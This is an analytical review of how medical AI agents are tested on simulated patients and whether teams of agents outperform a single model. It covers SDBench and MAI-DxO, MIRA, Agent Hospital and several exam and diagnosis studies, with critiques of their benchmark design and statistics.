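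MedQA is public, so a model may have seen its questions in training and might recognise a case from the opening complaint and skip questioning the patient. ClinicalMC includes a check on this problem, because one of the models it tests, Asclepius, had trained on the case reports behind the English set. Asclepius averaged under 13%, but it scored exactly zero on several tasks, probably because it could not follow the format. Its low average is therefore weak evidence about whether memorised cases give an advantage.

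### Training doctor agents on simulated patients

A simulator that can test doctor agents can also give them practice. In *Agent Hospital*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) built a simulated hospital at Tsinghua University where language model agents play all the patients, nurses and doctors. The doctor agents treated tens of thousands of patients, a number that human doctors would need several years to treat.

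The agents improve without any change to the underlying model, much as with AgentClinic's notebook. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) describes the method. Each simulated patient has a record, prepared in advance from medical knowledge, that the doctor agents cannot see. When a doctor agent handles a case correctly, the case goes into a library of records. When it makes a mistake, it derives a general principle from the error, and the principle goes into an "experience base" only after a check. For each new patient, the program searches both stores for similar material and adds what it finds to the agent's context.

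Practice on invented patients also helped the agents answer questions from outside the simulated hospital. Li and colleagues report that the trained agents outperformed the best existing medical agent methods on MedQA. But MedQA's written questions supply all the facts, and AgentClinic found that scores on them only weakly predict how a model performs when it has to ask for information. The result is evidence of better medical reasoning or recall, but it does not show that the agents became better at interviewing patients, which is the skill a simulated hospital seems best suited to teach.

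*OpenHospital* (2026) measured clinical skills more directly. Over 22 batches of training cases, its doctor agents' diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.3%, and the share of their test orders that were appropriate rose from 45.1% to 61.3%. Their treatment plans improved by only three points. The agents learned to order tests more selectively, but the scores come from the same simulated hospital in which they practised. An agent can improve there by learning medicine or by learning the habits of the patient agents, and distinguishing between the two would require testing on patients from elsewhere.

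## Comparisons with doctors on simulated cases

Simulator scores are hard to interpret unless doctors have tried the same cases. AgentClinic tested three physicians, too few to represent the profession. In two larger, later comparisons, Microsoft tested 21 doctors against MAI-DxO, the five-role panel played by one model, and a German-led team tested ten doctors against MIRA, an agent that works in a simulated hospital record system. The AI was more accurate in both, but it led by more than 60 percentage points in Microsoft's first test and by about 10 over the more senior of the two groups of doctors in the MIRA study. Much of the difference between these leads probably comes from the choice of cases and the conditions under which the doctors worked.

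### SDBench and its gatekeeper

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAI-DxO and its test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). SDBench contains 304 consecutive cases from clinicopathological conferences, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. In these teaching sessions, an expert reasons through a difficult case whose answer the hospital already has. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a hormone-producing tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn.

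Each encounter opens with two or three sentences describing the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The doctor agent can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

An examiner agent called the gatekeeper answers the questions and returns the test results. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and has the whole case file, including the diagnosis. It follows rules that physicians devised and releases only what a doctor could learn from that question or test. It refuses vague requests, so an agent has to order a "CBC" (complete blood count) rather than "blood work".

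In early trials, doctors and models often asked for things that the published case did not mention. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", but such replies gave the doctors and models a clue. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result that fit the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

A group of physicians checked 508 replies, some real and some invented, for hints at the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, and decisive findings released too early. They flagged eight replies as potential problems and agreed after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. Zero leaks in 508 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% per reply. At the doctors' average of about 14 requests per case, a rate that high would produce a leak in 8% of encounters, far too few to explain the scores.

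The gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis when it invents a result, a subtler problem that the review does not settle. Nori and colleagues published a transcript about a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. MAI-DxO first proposed IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and ordered a blood test for it, for which the gatekeeper invented a normal result. The panel then proposed Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare build-up of abnormal cells in the tissues, and named the biopsy pattern that would prove it. The gatekeeper invented a biopsy with that pattern and matching leg X-rays. Real biopsies can miss the diseased tissue and real blood tests can mislead, but in SDBench a doctor or model that orders the right test is likely to get a textbook result.

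An assessor agent, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores 4 or 5, meaning that any missing detail would not change the patient's treatment much. Physicians who graded samples of the same diagnoses mostly agreed with the judge.

SDBench also estimates the cost of each work-up. Questions and physical examination count as a visit, which costs a flat $300 and ends when the agent orders a test. An agent that asks ten questions, orders a scan and then asks three more incurs charges for two visits and the scan. A language model translates test orders into US billing codes, and the program looks up their prices in one large US health system's 2023 list.

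These rules make questions very cheap. In the transcript, MAI-DxO asked the woman whether she had had recent imaging, and the gatekeeper replied with detailed findings from two CT scans and an MRI. Under the rules, the $300 visit covers that answer, whereas ordering the scans would have added their full price. The saving is legitimate because a real doctor can also read old scans, but the total reflects only what the agent ordered, not everything the diagnosis required.

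### Five roles played by one model

MAI-DxO (the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) asks a single language model to play five doctors:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Argues against the favourite, points to evidence that contradicts it and proposes tests that could disprove it |
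| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that are just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that would add little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent |

After each debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. In the published transcript, the debate takes up a few lines of one message. Dr. Test-Chooser adds some cheap blood tests, Dr. Challenger says that bone disease would change the picture, and Dr. Stewardship approves the order because it contains no duplicates. Since the roles share one model and the same case facts, the panel is closer to a structured prompt than to a meeting of specialists.

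The system can run in several modes. In the mode with a budget, a separate language model call estimates the price of each order, and the panel can then cancel tests. In the mode without a budget, Dr. Stewardship still comments on spending, but nothing tracks it. In the "ensemble" mode, several panels work on the case independently and another panel chooses the final diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues illustrate the panel's advantage with a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

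With o3 playing the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that a toxin inside the hospital might be the cause. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols showed raised acetone, and the panel gave the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

The saving came partly from the panel's choice of question, but it also depended on an honest answer, and the gatekeeper is meant to answer accurately. A real patient in alcohol withdrawal might well have given a false answer, and the panel would then have needed more tests.

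### The preprint's results

The preprint appeared in June 2025 with these results:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors (56 cases only) | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3 as panel, with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| o3 as panel, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| o3 as several panels (ensemble) | 85.5 | $7,184 |

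According to the abstract, MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the doctors, but o3 alone was nearly as accurate as MAI-DxO. Without a budget, MAI-DxO solved 249 of the 304 cases and o3 alone solved 239, a difference that was not statistically significant. MAI-DxO did clearly reduce o3's costs, by 40% without a budget and by about 70% with one.

Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, which raised scores by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. The gain was statistically significant for every model shown except o3 and o4-mini. Nori and colleagues suggest that a weaker model benefits from having to keep a list of possible diagnoses and choose its tests systematically, while a strong reasoning model already does much of this unprompted. If they are right, the gain in accuracy should shrink as models improve, although the saving might remain.

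The experiment cannot show that five roles were necessary. The plain models received a short prompt telling them to ask enough questions and order enough tests, but it did not mention price. The panel's instructions discouraged expensive tests and allowed at most three tests per round. A single paragraph asking o3 to keep a ranked list and avoid low-value tests might have saved just as much, and a fair test of the panel would include that condition. Nori and colleagues also compare the ensemble with one run of plain o3, so some of the ensemble's 6.9-point lead may come from repeated attempts rather than from the roles.

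Memorisation probably does not explain the scores. The developers kept the 56 newest cases hidden until they had settled the design, and most of these appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these 56 cases as on the older ones.

The doctors saw these same 56 cases, so the results can be compared directly. The o3 panel without a budget solved 47 of the 56, or 83.9%, against the doctors' average of 19.9%. It cost $5,084 per case, considerably more than the doctors. The panel had ordered its tests in batches, while the doctors made one request at a time. When the researchers made the panel work one request at a time too, its accuracy did not change and its cost fell to $3,991.

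### The paper in *Science*

*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, with new groups of results. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports Microsoft's accuracy figures as 83% for MAI-DxO on the 304 journal cases, 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches, and 22% for doctors who could not. Microsoft estimated that a diagnosis costs a half to a third of what existing systems spend, broadly in line with the preprint. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes MAI-DxO as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians, which matches the comparison with doctors who could use references.

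A second set of cases comes from anonymised hospital records of American emergency admissions and reads more like discharge summaries than teaching cases, according to *SDBench*, the project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these cases and doctors scored 47%. The doctors did much better than on the first set, while MAI-DxO's score barely changed, so its lead shrank to 33 points.

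Other researchers can now repeat parts of the study. Microsoft has released the code for running and scoring SDBench, with five invented cases that anyone can use. The journal cases require a licence, and the hospital records require training and a data agreement.

The *Science* paper also compares the panel with GPT-5 working alone. 字母榜 retells one case, in which a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone suspected a nerve disorder, ordered a series of tests and ended with an explanation that combined several causes. The panel noticed that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. The researchers picked this example, as they did the hand-sanitiser case, so it doesn't show how often the panel corrects a diagnosis that the model alone would get wrong. The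 ten-case margin in the preprint suggests that such corrections are fairly rare for a strong model.

### Generalists working alone

The preprint's 21 doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, had a median of 12 years' experience. In practice, such doctors would refer most of these patients to a specialist. According to 박, the technology site TechCrunch made the same objection to the *Science* results, saying that specialists or teams handle cases this hard.

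Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could master all the fields that the cases cover. They reply that a frontier model combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, and ask whether it should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. Each published case in SDBench has a known diagnosis because a hospital team eventually found one, with specialists, scans and as much time as it needed. The benchmark scores answers against that diagnosis, so the hospital team in effect scores 100%. The results are therefore evidence that MAI-DxO beats a generalist with nobody to consult, which matters for a remote clinic, but not that it beats a hospital team.

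The preprint's doctors also worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, because the researchers wanted to measure their unaided ability and prevent them from finding the published cases online. The *Science* paper addresses most of the objection to this restriction by including a group of doctors who could use references. References seem to have added about 14 points, but the doctors were still 47 points behind.

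The doctors' effort is harder to assess. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, and no patient's health depended on their answers. They averaged 36 cases each at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours of diagnosis by text. Doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so some wrong answers may have come from doctors who stopped early. The best doctor scored 41%, twice the average but still below GPT-4o.

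The doctors and the models also worked entirely in writing. This put only the doctors at a disadvantage, because they rely heavily on what they can see, such as a rash, to recognise illness. Nori and colleagues suggest adding images in future versions.

### Patients who are always ill

Every patient in the journal cases has a disease notable enough to publish, so none is healthy or has a minor complaint that will pass. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives, and that they do not know whether the gains on hard cases carry over to everyday medicine.

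Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 tired patients have a rare disease. An agent correctly identifies 85 of them, but it also diagnoses the disease in 2% of the 99,900 patients who do not have it, which is 1,998 people. Only 85 of its 2,083 diagnoses of the disease are then correct, or about 4%. A benchmark with only sick patients would measure the 85% but not the false alarms. SDBench may even favour an agent that readily suspects rare diseases, which would lead to many needless biopsies in general practice.

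The emergency cases are closer to ordinary hospital work, but they too come from people ill enough to have hospital records. The cost estimate leaves out other consequences of over-testing, such as pain, risk and waiting. Nori and colleagues call their costs "first-order approximations" but argue that these figures still allow comparisons because the same prices apply to every candidate.

### A gatekeeper that speaks like a chart

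In the transcript, MAI-DxO asked the 63-year-old woman to describe her main problems in her own words. The gatekeeper replied with "progressive dyspnea on exertion", "orthopnea requiring three pillows" and "postprandial nausea". A patient would say that she gets out of breath on the stairs, has to sleep propped up and feels sick after eating. The gatekeeper had already turned such remarks into medical findings, which is part of a doctor's work.

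The gatekeeper was also precise about dates and doses, and it answered five long questions at once without losing track. Nori and colleagues chose this design deliberately. They describe the gatekeeper as an "oracle" about the patient and say they were measuring accuracy and cost, not qualities such as empathy. The design is reasonable for studying which questions and tests an agent selects. However, it means SDBench tests planning a work-up far more than interviewing a patient, and a high score is weak evidence of how MAI-DxO would cope with someone vague, frightened or hard of hearing. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes, and Microsoft has planned a study at a Boston hospital.

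### MIRA, a single doctor agent

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) took on more common diseases and handled treatment as well as diagnosis. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) describes two agents, MIRA as the physician and another as the patient. MIRA works alone, so the study is multi-agent only because an agent also plays the patient.

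Instead of a team of agents, MIRA has 11 tools, which it uses inside a sealed-off copy of an electronic record system. They let it request examination findings, choose among 246 blood tests, order scans, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit the patient. One tool sends the conversation to a separate OpenAI model, o1-preview, which returns a plan for the next steps. This resembles consulting a colleague, but the second model only plans and has no distinct clinical role. Ferber and colleagues suggest adding a sub-agent to monitor costs, an idea they take from MAI-DxO.

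The 574 test cases come from MIMIC-IV, the collection of hospital records that AgentClinic also used. Each patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. MIRA's diagnosis matched the one recorded at discharge in 88.9% of cases. The match rate ranged from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis.

Two groups of doctors worked through 311 of the cases with the same patient agent and information as MIRA. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of these correctly. The first group, four board-certified physicians, averaged 78.1%. The second group had four residents and two board-certified physicians, a mix chosen to resemble the staff of a German emergency department, and averaged 71.1%. The gap was widest in pancreatitis, where MIRA scored 95.2% and the two groups scored 78.6% and 61.9%.

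A lead of about 10 points over experienced doctors is more believable than one of 60, because common emergencies are a fairer test of a general physician than published diagnostic puzzles. But the software may still account for some of the 10-point lead. The researchers left out ready-made panels such as a standard blood count, which doctors normally order with one tick, so everyone apparently had to select each blood test separately. That is tedious for a busy person but not for an agent. MIRA obtained 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, while the board-certified physicians obtained 28.3%. MIRA also requested a physical examination more often, in 97.1% of cases against 87.8%, but a doctor at the bedside examines the patient without filling in a request.

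The patient agent was better protected against leaks than the designs described earlier. It held only the history recorded by the real patient's doctors, and it revealed no diagnosis prematurely in any of 933 conversations. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that its answers may be tidier than real speech, but argue that this affects MIRA and the doctors equally. Although both questioned the same patient agent, its tidy written answers may have helped MIRA more, because language models handle such answers best and doctors are used to less orderly speech.

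Ferber and colleagues also tested six variations of the patient agent, including ones with severe anxiety, a conviction of having cancer, or a different sex. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10 points, and none of the drops remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They conclude that MIRA is robust to these changes. But with only 80 cases per variation, the uncertainty is wide, and changing the patient's sex could plausibly have lowered accuracy by as much as 17.5 points.

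Unlike SDBench, the MIRA study also assessed treatment. MIRA's prescriptions followed clinical guidelines more often than those of the board-certified physicians, by an average of 35 points. A physician who checked 56 of its cases found no dangerous drug interactions, allergy conflicts or unsafe opioid doses, but 56 cases are too few to rule out a serious error in one of every 20 or 30 patients. The most common prescribing error was the wrong route, such as by mouth or into a vein, which occurred in 15 of 468 prescriptions.

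All the patients in the main test had been ill enough for admission. A separate experiment with 80 constructed cases added people whom an emergency department had sent home, and MIRA had to decide whether to admit or discharge each patient. It admitted every patient who needed admission. Among those who could have gone home, it also admitted six of the 20 with lung clots and three of the 22 with pneumonia. SDBench's journal cases cannot reveal this kind of over-caution.

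### The same emergencies without a conversation

In November 2026, Bao, Wu and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the MIRA paper, reused many of the same records in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. They tested a successor, MIRA-v2, on 546 admissions covering 12 diseases. Its accuracy ranged from 86.1% with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 5.

Bao and colleagues also tested Decision2Care, a system that writes no text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every available option, and a simple program carries out the most likely one. Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of cases correctly, with a median time of 2.2 seconds per case. The text-writing system they compared it with took more than 90 seconds and cost more than 15 times as much. The board-certified physicians in the MIRA study had correctly diagnosed 77.6% of the 290 cases used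 for comparison. When Bao and colleagues adjusted for the mix of diseases, Decision2Care scored 84.6%.

Decision2Care's recorded probabilities also show how hard the cases were. Before ordering any tests, it ranked the correct disease first in 71.4% of runs. But it had the advantage over real emergency doctors of choosing from only the 12 diseases and "none of these", and of starting with a history drawn from notes that doctors had written after seeing the patient.

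MIRA and Decision2Care both scored higher than the doctors, and neither system used a panel of any kind. An AI system therefore does not need several doctor agents to outscore doctors, at least on common emergencies.

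## Experiments comparing a team of agents with one model

If a single doctor agent can outscore doctors, the case for using a team depends on how it compares with the same model working alone. Teams have scored much higher in some of these comparisons, especially in diagnosis. Their lead usually shrinks when the single model gets better instructions, the same reference material or several attempts at the question. On exam-style questions, the single model often scores higher.

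### What a fair comparison requires

A team of agents usually differs from a single model in several ways. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Consilium* that a typical medical team makes more calls to the model, reads longer inputs, follows different instructions and has an extra agent to combine the answers. Some teams can also search medical references that the single model isn't given. If the team scores higher, any of these differences could be the cause. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem for agent systems in general, where it is often hard to tell whether an improvement comes from a better design or a better underlying model.

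A fair comparison gives both sides the same model, information, reference texts and tools, and lets them ask the patient the same number of questions. It also gives them the same amount of computation, which researchers usually count in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A panel of three specialist agents and a moderator needs at least four calls to the model, while a single answer needs one.

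The single model can also use extra calls. In self-consistency, it answers the same question several times and a program picks the most common answer. The attempts are independent, so any gain comes from repetition alone. Chain-of-thought prompting, which uses even less computation, instructs the model to reason step by step before it answers. If a team beats one quick answer but loses to these methods, the result is evidence that extra computation helps, but not that discussion does. Bokov and colleagues cite work outside medicine suggesting that, with equal computation, debate between agents beats self-consistency by much less than it beats a single answer.

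### Why copies of one model add little when they vote

Suppose that three voters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Voting would then raise accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. But three copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that they simply share one answer in 70% of cases, and that this answer is right 80% of the time. In the other 30% they answer independently. The majority is now right in

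0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.896 ≈ 0.829

of cases, or about 82.9%. The gain has fallen from 9.6 points to 2.9, for three times the computation.

A majority vote can also make the result worse. Suppose a patient mentions a subtle clue that each specialist agent notices only 30% of the time, again independently. The chance that at least two of three notice it is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%, which is lower than one agent's 30%. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. A panel that follows up every suggestion would therefore catch the clue about three times as often as one that requires a majority, but it would also follow up more false leads.

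In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) tested a panel with this kind of majority rule, where the moderator discards any claim that only one of three specialists makes. In the chest-pain consultation, such a moderator could have discarded the cardiology agent's advice to repeat the troponin test.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBoard*, tested self-consistency, a vote among repeated answers from one model, on 200 MedQA questions with DeepSeek-V3. Voting raised accuracy from 77.5% to 77.7% when the model answered directly, and from 87.3% to 89.9% when it reasoned step by step. With only 200 questions, both gains are small enough to be due to chance. If the larger gain is real, one plausible reason is that written reasoning varies from one attempt to the next, so the attempts share fewer mistakes.

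Discussion could do more than voting, because an agent with the wrong answer can read a good argument and switch to the right one. A bad argument can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer, and *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) treats agreement on a wrong answer as a hazard of medical teams in particular.

### Exam-style questions

MedAgents and MDAgents, both from 2024, became the standard examples of medical agent teams. In MedAgents, agents representing different specialties assess a question separately, then discuss it over several rounds to reach a shared decision. MDAgents first estimates how hard the question is, then gives it to one agent or to a group. According to Zhu and colleagues, teams won on seven of ten tasks in the original MDAgents evaluation.

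They then tested both systems again, with DeepSeek-V3 as every agent and as the single model. The table shows their MedQA results beside those from a second test, which Chen and colleagues ran with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 to evaluate Aegle, their system for first outpatient consultations. In that test, the doctor side had to question the patient before making a diagnosis. Both columns give the percentage of correct answers.

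| Method | MedQA exam questions | Diagnosis after a consultation |
|---|---|---|
| One model, direct answer | 77.5 | 25.6 |
| One model, step by step | 87.3 | 39.6 |
| One model, step by step, with voting | 89.9 | not tested |
| MDAgents | 78.8 | 25.7 |
| MedAgents | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Aegle | not tested | 46.9 |

On MedQA, MedAgents scored almost eight points higher than the same model answering directly. But the model scored two points higher than MedAgents when it reasoned step by step on its own, and almost five points higher when voting was added. The two-point gap could be chance, but the results show no sign that the team has an advantage over one model reasoning step by step.

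On both tests, the two older systems scored about the same as a single model: MDAgents matched one that answered directly, and MedAgents matched one that reasoned step by step. Much of what MedAgents adds may therefore come from the reasoning its agents write out, which a single model can also do.

The results varied on other kinds of questions. On multiple-choice questions about research abstracts, MedAgents and the best single-model method were half a point apart. When the answers had to be free text, a single model answering directly scored 91.2 and the best team scored 81.7. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the single model's score by a similar amount, so the team's lower score may be due to longer deliberation, or to how the assessor agent graded the resulting answers, rather than to teamwork itself.

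A team did help with multiple-choice questions about radiology images, where MedAgents scored 77.1% and the best single-model method scored 69.6%. But M³AE, a conventional image-and-text model trained on this kind of material, scored 89.1%. A hospital that wants to classify scans probably has more to gain from a specially trained model than from replacing one general model with several.

Newer models leave less room for a team of agents to improve on a single model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) notes that recent frontier models exceed 90% on MedQA, so even a perfect team would add less than ten percentage points.

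Jang and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with their optional reasoning modes switched off. They compared one model with three team designs: the panel described above, a debate between three equals, and a hierarchy in which three agents propose answers, three more revise them and a seventh writes the final version. The same model filled every role. The tasks were to answer exam questions, answer questions about a patient's discharge notes, and find unsupported statements in a discharge summary.

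Teams scored higher than the single model in 23 of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence of a general benefit, because teams would win about 18 by chance if teamwork made no difference. The best score on the exam questions rose from 87.5% to 89.5%, a gain of four questions out of 200, but 89.5% was the highest of several team results. GPT-5.4-mini improved more at finding unsupported statements, with its F1 score rising from 41.5 to 49.7. That task involves searching a document for many separate errors, so one agent may find errors that another misses.

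### Correct answers with unsupported reasons

A doctor who consults an AI system also reads its reasons, and a team of agents could improve the answer while making the reasons worse. Jang and colleagues split each written explanation into single claims and had a language model check each claim against the case, the official explanation or medical textbooks. Depending on the task, they counted a claim as a hallucination if it contradicted these sources, if no source could confirm or refute it, or if it contradicted another claim.

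Only 12 of the 36 comparisons showed a clear change in the hallucination rate. The rate fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across the other three models. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made little difference. With GPT-5.4-mini in the panel, for instance, the rate on exam questions went from 13.1% to 13.6%.

The choice of model to write the final answer mattered more. Jang and colleagues took the answers that six Qwen3-32B agents had already written and used GPT-5.4-mini to combine them. The share of claims that contradicted a source was 4.3%, compared with 9.3% when Qwen3-32B combined the answers. A developer who can afford one strong model might therefore do better to use it for the final answer than to add more agents.

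### Diagnosis

The multi-agent conversation framework, published in 2025, is the clearest success for a team in diagnosis. Several doctor agents discuss a case under a supervisor agent and can recommend further tests. The system ran on GPT-4 and worked best with four doctor agents. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 34.11% of 302 rare-disease cases, compared with 19.65% for GPT-4 alone, a difference of about 44 cases.

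Rare diseases probably suit a team because a model's first answer is seldom right. More agents generate more candidates, and the supervisor only has to recognise the right one if it is among them. But repeated attempts by one model would also produce more candidates, and Bokov and colleagues note that the study does not fully separate the effect of discussion from that of extra computation.

GPT-4 is also an old model. MAI-DxO's panel added little to the accuracy of a strong model, so a team built on a late-2026 model would probably gain less than 14 points.

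Aegle's result is more informative because Chen and colleagues kept the model constant and included stronger single-model methods. They tested it on ClinicalBench, a set of 1,500 Chinese hospital cases from 24 departments. Aegle scored 21.3 points higher than a direct answer, and step-by-step reasoning alone achieved about two-thirds of that gain. Aegle's 7.3-point lead over step-by-step reasoning is some of the best evidence that a team can improve diagnosis.

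However, Aegle and the single models did not have the same information by the end of the consultation. Aegle's consultations averaged 10.2 turns, while those of the model reasoning step by step averaged 6.4. Well-chosen extra questions, which Aegle's specialists propose throughout the interview, should help with diagnosis. Longer consultations do not guarantee a better diagnosis, though, since the model without special instructions averaged 20.5 turns and did worst.

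Chen and colleagues also removed parts of Aegle one at a time and graded the resulting medical notes. Scores fell most when they removed the structured record, which keeps the patient's findings separate from the conclusions until the interview is over. Replacing the system's questions with a fixed textbook list made consultations much longer and the reasoning worse. Scores fell less when the specialists no longer worked in isolation or when the orchestrator could no longer choose among them.

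A single model could also keep a structured record and finish it before proposing a diagnosis. Without a test of that arrangement, the 7.3 points could come from the record rather than from the specialists. Aegle also relies on fewer specialists than its description suggests, with an average of 1.4 active in each round. MedAgents had about five and was less accurate.

The grades for written notes were a poor guide to diagnostic accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, the assessor, gave MDAgents' notes 68.4 for clinical reasoning, higher than the 64.7 it gave to a single model reasoning step by step. But MDAgents reached the correct diagnosis in 25.7% of cases, compared with 39.6% for the single model.

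Bokov and colleagues used similar grading to study second opinions on 190 published cases. In their system, specialist agents first write separate opinions. A moderator then combines these into a report, which the specialists review for up to five rounds. Across eight models, the final reports scored higher than the leading specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The agent writing the final report had all the opinions and reviews, so the result supports reviewing and revising a draft, but one model that revised its own opinion as many times might do as well.

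In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) found a less certain gain from adding agents and tools. They tested OpenManus, an agent system that can browse the web and run code, on AgentClinic's MedQA cases. Its underlying model, Llama-4, diagnosed 51.4% of cases correctly alone, and the standard version of OpenManus diagnosed 48.1%. Instructing OpenManus to act as a physician's assistant raised its accuracy to 56.5%, and encouraging it to use tools raised it to 60.3%. Even the best version's nine-point lead over Llama-4 was not statistically significant, and most of the improvement within OpenManus came from rewriting the instructions.

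### Taking a history before the visit

Before a patient sees a doctor, somebody can choose the right department and collect the medical history. These tasks divide naturally into topics, and *From Passive to Proactive* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of eight agents built to do them. Six agents do the clinical work, one plays the patient, and one grades the result.

The system breaks most of the work into 13 subtasks. Two concern the choice of department, six cover the present illness, such as how it began and what treatment the patient has tried, and five cover medical history, such as past operations and allergies. After each answer, one agent updates the notes and another scores the unfinished subtasks from 0 to 1, removing any that reach 0.85. A controller agent picks the next subtask, and two more agents plan and write the question. A sixth agent recommends a department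 until the choice of department is complete.

Yu and colleagues used 1,372 records from a Chinese medical website, with an agent playing each patient. The system completed 98.2% of the subtasks when the controller chose the order and 93.1% when it followed a fixed order, a difference of about two-thirds of a subtask per patient out of 13. The comparison supports letting the conversation determine the next question, but it does not test whether six agents do this better than one, because both versions used the team. One of the system's own agents scored the subtasks, so the completion rates reflect the system's own standard.

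The system chose the right main department for 87.0% of patients and the right subdivision for 80.5%. These figures may be too favourable because of how the researchers selected the records. They ran their own department-prediction model on 2,263 records and automatically kept those where the model agreed with the original hospital. Medical professionals reviewed the rest, and 891 of those were dropped. Some of the dropped records were surely wrong, but others may have been hard to classify.

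Eighteen physicians rated the notes for 40 patients, with nine ratings for each patient. On a scale from 1 to 5, the notes averaged 4.56 for the main complaint, 4.48 for the present illness and 4.69 for the past history. These scores are high, but the study had no notes from a single model or a nurse for comparison. The physicians also saw only five of the 20 turns in each conversation, so they could not check whether the notes left out anything from the other 15.

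One example shows how an error might go unnoticed. A patient with two weeks of neck pain says his neck cramped on the night the pain began, but the notes date the cramp to the day before the visit. An exchange missing from the published excerpt may explain the difference. Nine physicians rated the notes' account of the illness 4.67 on average.

Aegle's evaluation offers some evidence on whether a team interviews patients better than a single agent using the same model. The assessor scored Aegle 4.94 out of 5 for checking what the patient said, compared with 4.63 for the same model working alone and reasoning step by step. But another single model, GLM-4.6, scored 4.97, and most of the scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish a good interviewer from a very good one. It is therefore still unclear whether a team takes a better history than one model with a checklist.

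### Screening for depression

*A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (Ye, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a mental health assessment among four agents. The first extracts symptoms from an interview transcript, and the second retrieves psychiatric criteria. The third estimates the severity of depression as a score on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The fourth checks the reasoning against the transcript.

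Ye and colleagues used 184 interviews, reserving 37 for the final test. With Qwen2.5 as the model throughout, estimates of a patient's score were off by an average of 5.35 points when one model answered directly, 5.18 when it reasoned step by step, and 5.02 when the team answered. Step-by-step reasoning thus achieved about half of the team's improvement. They report that the team's gain over the direct answer was statistically significant, but they did not test its smaller gain over step-by-step reasoning.

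The single model also had no access to the psychiatric criteria. When Ye and colleagues removed the agent that retrieves them, so that neither system had the criteria, the team's error rose to 5.19, practically the same as for one model reasoning step by step. The simplest improvement might be to give the single model the criteria.

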